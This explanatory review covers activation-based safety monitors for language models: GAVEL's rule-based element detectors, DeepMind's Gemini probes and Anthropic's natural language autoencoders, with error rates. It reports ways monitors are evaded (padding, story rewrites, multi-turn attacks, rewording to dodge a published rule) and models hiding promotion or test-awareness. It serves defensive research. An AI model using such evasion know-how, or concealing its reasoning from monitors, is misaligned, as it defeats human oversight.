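A short rule can't independently evaluate an essay or a computer program as a whole, so monitors for language models mostly check for specific properties. Many use only the model's text, including its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team expects that text to become less informative. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

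The monitor that comes closest to a readable rule set over activations is the one that Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built from 23 named "cognitive elements". Some elements are topics, such as taxation, and others are things the model does, such as making a threat or posing as a human. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 writes about 300 short texts that illustrate each element.
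2. The model that needs monitoring revises each text after an instruction to think about the element. The researchers record the outputs of its attention heads as it writes.
3. A small recurrent network learns to estimate from these numbers how likely each element is to be present, five tokens at a time.
4. Hand-written rules combine the elements with "and", "or" and "not". An element usually counts as present if it has appeared anywhere in the conversation.

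Three of the nine rules that Rozenfeld and colleagues tested are:

| Misuse | The rule fires if the conversation contains |
|---|---|
| Phishing | creating content AND (telling someone to click OR telling someone to provide something OR personal information) |
| Tax scam | a threat AND taxation |
| Election propaganda | creating content AND electoral politics |

When a rule fires, the system can stop the model, replace its answer or steer its activations. People write the rules, but Rozenfeld and colleagues also provide a tool that uses language models to draft the elements, texts and rules.

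People choose the rule's conditions, so a spurious cue in the training data can't enter the rule, but it can still enter the element detectors, which learn from examples like any other classifier and are no more readable. GAVEL is in effect a concept bottleneck with a hand-written final step, and it can fail as other concept bottlenecks do.

The rate of false alarms can depend heavily on which part of the model the detectors read. In one comparison by Rozenfeld and colleagues, using the model's hidden states instead of its attention outputs raised false alarms from 1% to 20% on harmless data, and from 14% to 47% on harmless conversations about online shopping.

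A rule's logic also affects its errors. If each detector wrongly fires in 10% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, a rule that requires two elements will fire in 1% of harmless conversations. A group of eight alternatives joined by "or", like the one in GAVEL's rule for romance scams, will be satisfied in 57%. Requiring several elements also makes a rule miss some real cases, because one missed element is enough to stop it from firing.

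### Precision and false alarms

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the rules on Mistral-7B, a small open model. For each of nine kinds of misuse, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The researchers set aside some of the harmful conversations to choose thresholds. The table gives averages over the nine kinds. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations flagged and the share of harmless ones not flagged.

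| Detector | AUROC | Balanced accuracy | False alarms on related harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 0.99 | 0.96 | under 1% |
| Activation classifier for each kind of misuse | 0.97 | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4, Meta's text filter | 0.87 | 0.93 | 3% |
| OpenAI's text filter | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |

The text filters are a weak baseline here, because their makers didn't design them for several of these scams. The activation classifier is the fairest comparison. GAVEL's largest lead over it in balanced accuracy was on election propaganda (0.98 against 0.75). The difference in false alarms came largely from phishing, where the classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations. But Rozenfeld and colleagues list only malicious dialogues as the classifier's training data. Such a classifier normally learns from harmless examples too, and training it on ones that resemble the malicious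 dialogues might have prevented many of those false alarms.

However, GAVEL raised more false alarms than the activation classifier on ordinary chats from UltraChat, a public collection. It flagged 8.8% of these conversations, while the classifier flagged 3%. If one conversation in 1,000 is a real misuse, a monitor with GAVEL's rate raises almost 90 false alarms for each real case. On a second collection, of everyday dialogues, GAVEL's rate was 0.8%. The near-zero rates on related conversations also vary between experiments. For online-shopping scams, the rate is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in another and 14% in the comparison of attention outputs with hidden states.

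### GAVEL under distribution shift

The best evidence that GAVEL still works when the data change is its performance in other languages. Although the example texts were all in English, four of the rules caught 86% to 98% of harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin, with false-alarm rates of 2% or less. By contrast, the sparse-autoencoder feature for "living room" didn't activate on French text.

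Rozenfeld and colleagues also disguised the harmful conversations by padding them with harmless chatter. GAVEL still caught at least 86% of each kind, while GPT-4, which read only the text, caught between 0% and 55%. When they told the model to achieve its goal without being detected, GAVEL beat or matched GPT-4 on eight of the nine kinds, but its hit rate on tax scams fell from 86% to 71%, below GPT-4's 91%. In a separate test, where a model secretly promoted a medical service while giving advice, GAVEL caught 73% of cases and GPT-4 caught 24%.

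Rozenfeld and colleagues report only hit rates for the padded conversations, not false-alarm rates. Padding can't hide an element, since one appearance anywhere is enough for it to count, but a long harmless conversation gives every detector more chances to fire by mistake. On outside benchmarks, GAVEL caught 76% of phishing requests in one collection and 91% to 98% of harmful texts in two others, again with no false-alarm rates reported. The drafting tool wrote new elements and rules from a description of each benchmark, so these figures also don't show how well an existing rule works on new data.

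### Probes in Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) measured how both kinds of error change when inputs get very long. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. These probes are not readable rules, but they show which problems a detector meets in service.

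The training prompts were short, while many of the long test prompts contained more than 900,000 tokens of computer code. The researchers also tested conversations that turn malicious over several turns, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. The table gives error rates in percent:

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
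|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 0.5 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 43.4 | 0.0 |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 20.9 | 38.5 | 82.1 |
| Best short window (selected probe) | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 42.5 | 1.2 |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 35.5 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to judge the prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 20.7 | 0.7 |

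The linear probe's performance collapses because the probe averages its scores over all tokens. If 200 tokens of an attack each score +5 and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

Taking the highest score at any position finds the attack but causes too many false alarms on long prompts. If each of 900,000 positions has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt has about a 59% chance of at least one. The selected probe avoids both missed attacks and false alarms fairly well. It computes a weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest average, so a single stray token matters less.

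Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much. The improvements came from changing how the probe combines its scores or changing its training examples, not from making it readable.

Other shifts remain largely unsolved. The selected probe still missed more than 40% of the attacks rewritten as stories. It also missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, although its training data included attacks of this type. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defense.

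They also combined the probe with a language model, which handles only the cases the probe is uncertain about. One such combination had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. This arrangement misses any attack that the probe confidently scores as harmless. An alarm triggered by disagreement between the probe and the language model might catch such an attack, but it would require running the language model on every case, which is the expense the probe is meant to avoid.

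### Activations translated into text

A newer method from Anthropic produces descriptions instead of scores. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards accurate reconstruction. The trained systems recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

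This objective doesn't require the description to be true. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language account of the method, explains that descriptions are judged by reconstruction because we don't know which thoughts an activation encodes and so can't check a description directly.

The descriptions have still been useful in audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model treated the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The descriptions also sometimes described the model as suspecting a test when it didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't verify any single case, but such descriptions were more common in test transcripts than in real use, and became rarer when the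 researchers made the tests more realistic.

Descriptions can also contain false details, as when a description of a text about a dynasty names a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur across neighboring tokens. An investigator can do this and then check the findings in another way, as they did with the Russian answers. But a monitor has to decide about each conversation as it happens, and something still has to read the description and judge whether it is alarming.

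Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations directly because written reasoning may come to reveal less. It is still unclear how far to trust such monitors. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Auditing and editing

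A readable monitor can be useful even if it is no more robust than a probe. GAVEL's election rule doesn't mention propaganda, so if its two detectors work, the rule will flag a student's essay about a past election. A reviewer can notice this by reading the rule before the system goes into service, and add a condition. Correcting the same fault in a probe would require new examples and retraining.

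A rule can also show why it raised an alarm. GAVEL, for example, shows which elements triggered the rule and where they appeared in the conversation, so a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm faster. Reviewers can therefore tolerate a somewhat higher false-alarm rate, though probably not 90 false alarms for every real one.

Users can edit rules by recombining existing elements without retraining anything, but adding a new element requires new example texts and a retrained detector. For instance, the rule for hidden medical promotion needed elements for healthcare and promotion that weren't among the original 23. Each monitored model also needs its own detectors, although models can share the example texts and rules.

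Single neurons may be an easier source of readable detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without labelled examples, using what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. They also helped an auditor find behaviors that someone had deliberately hidden in a model, a task where clues are useful even if some are wrong.

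Readable names can also make people trust a monitor too much. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. A reviewer who reads the rule "a threat AND taxation" can check its logic but can't tell from it whether the threat detector responds to threats.

Rozenfeld and colleagues want organizations to share rules publicly, as security teams already do for computer viruses and network attacks. Attackers could then read the rules too. The tax rule requires a threat, so a scam that promises a refund instead might never trigger it. Defenders can add a rule for refunds within minutes if the elements it needs exist, but only after someone notices the scam.
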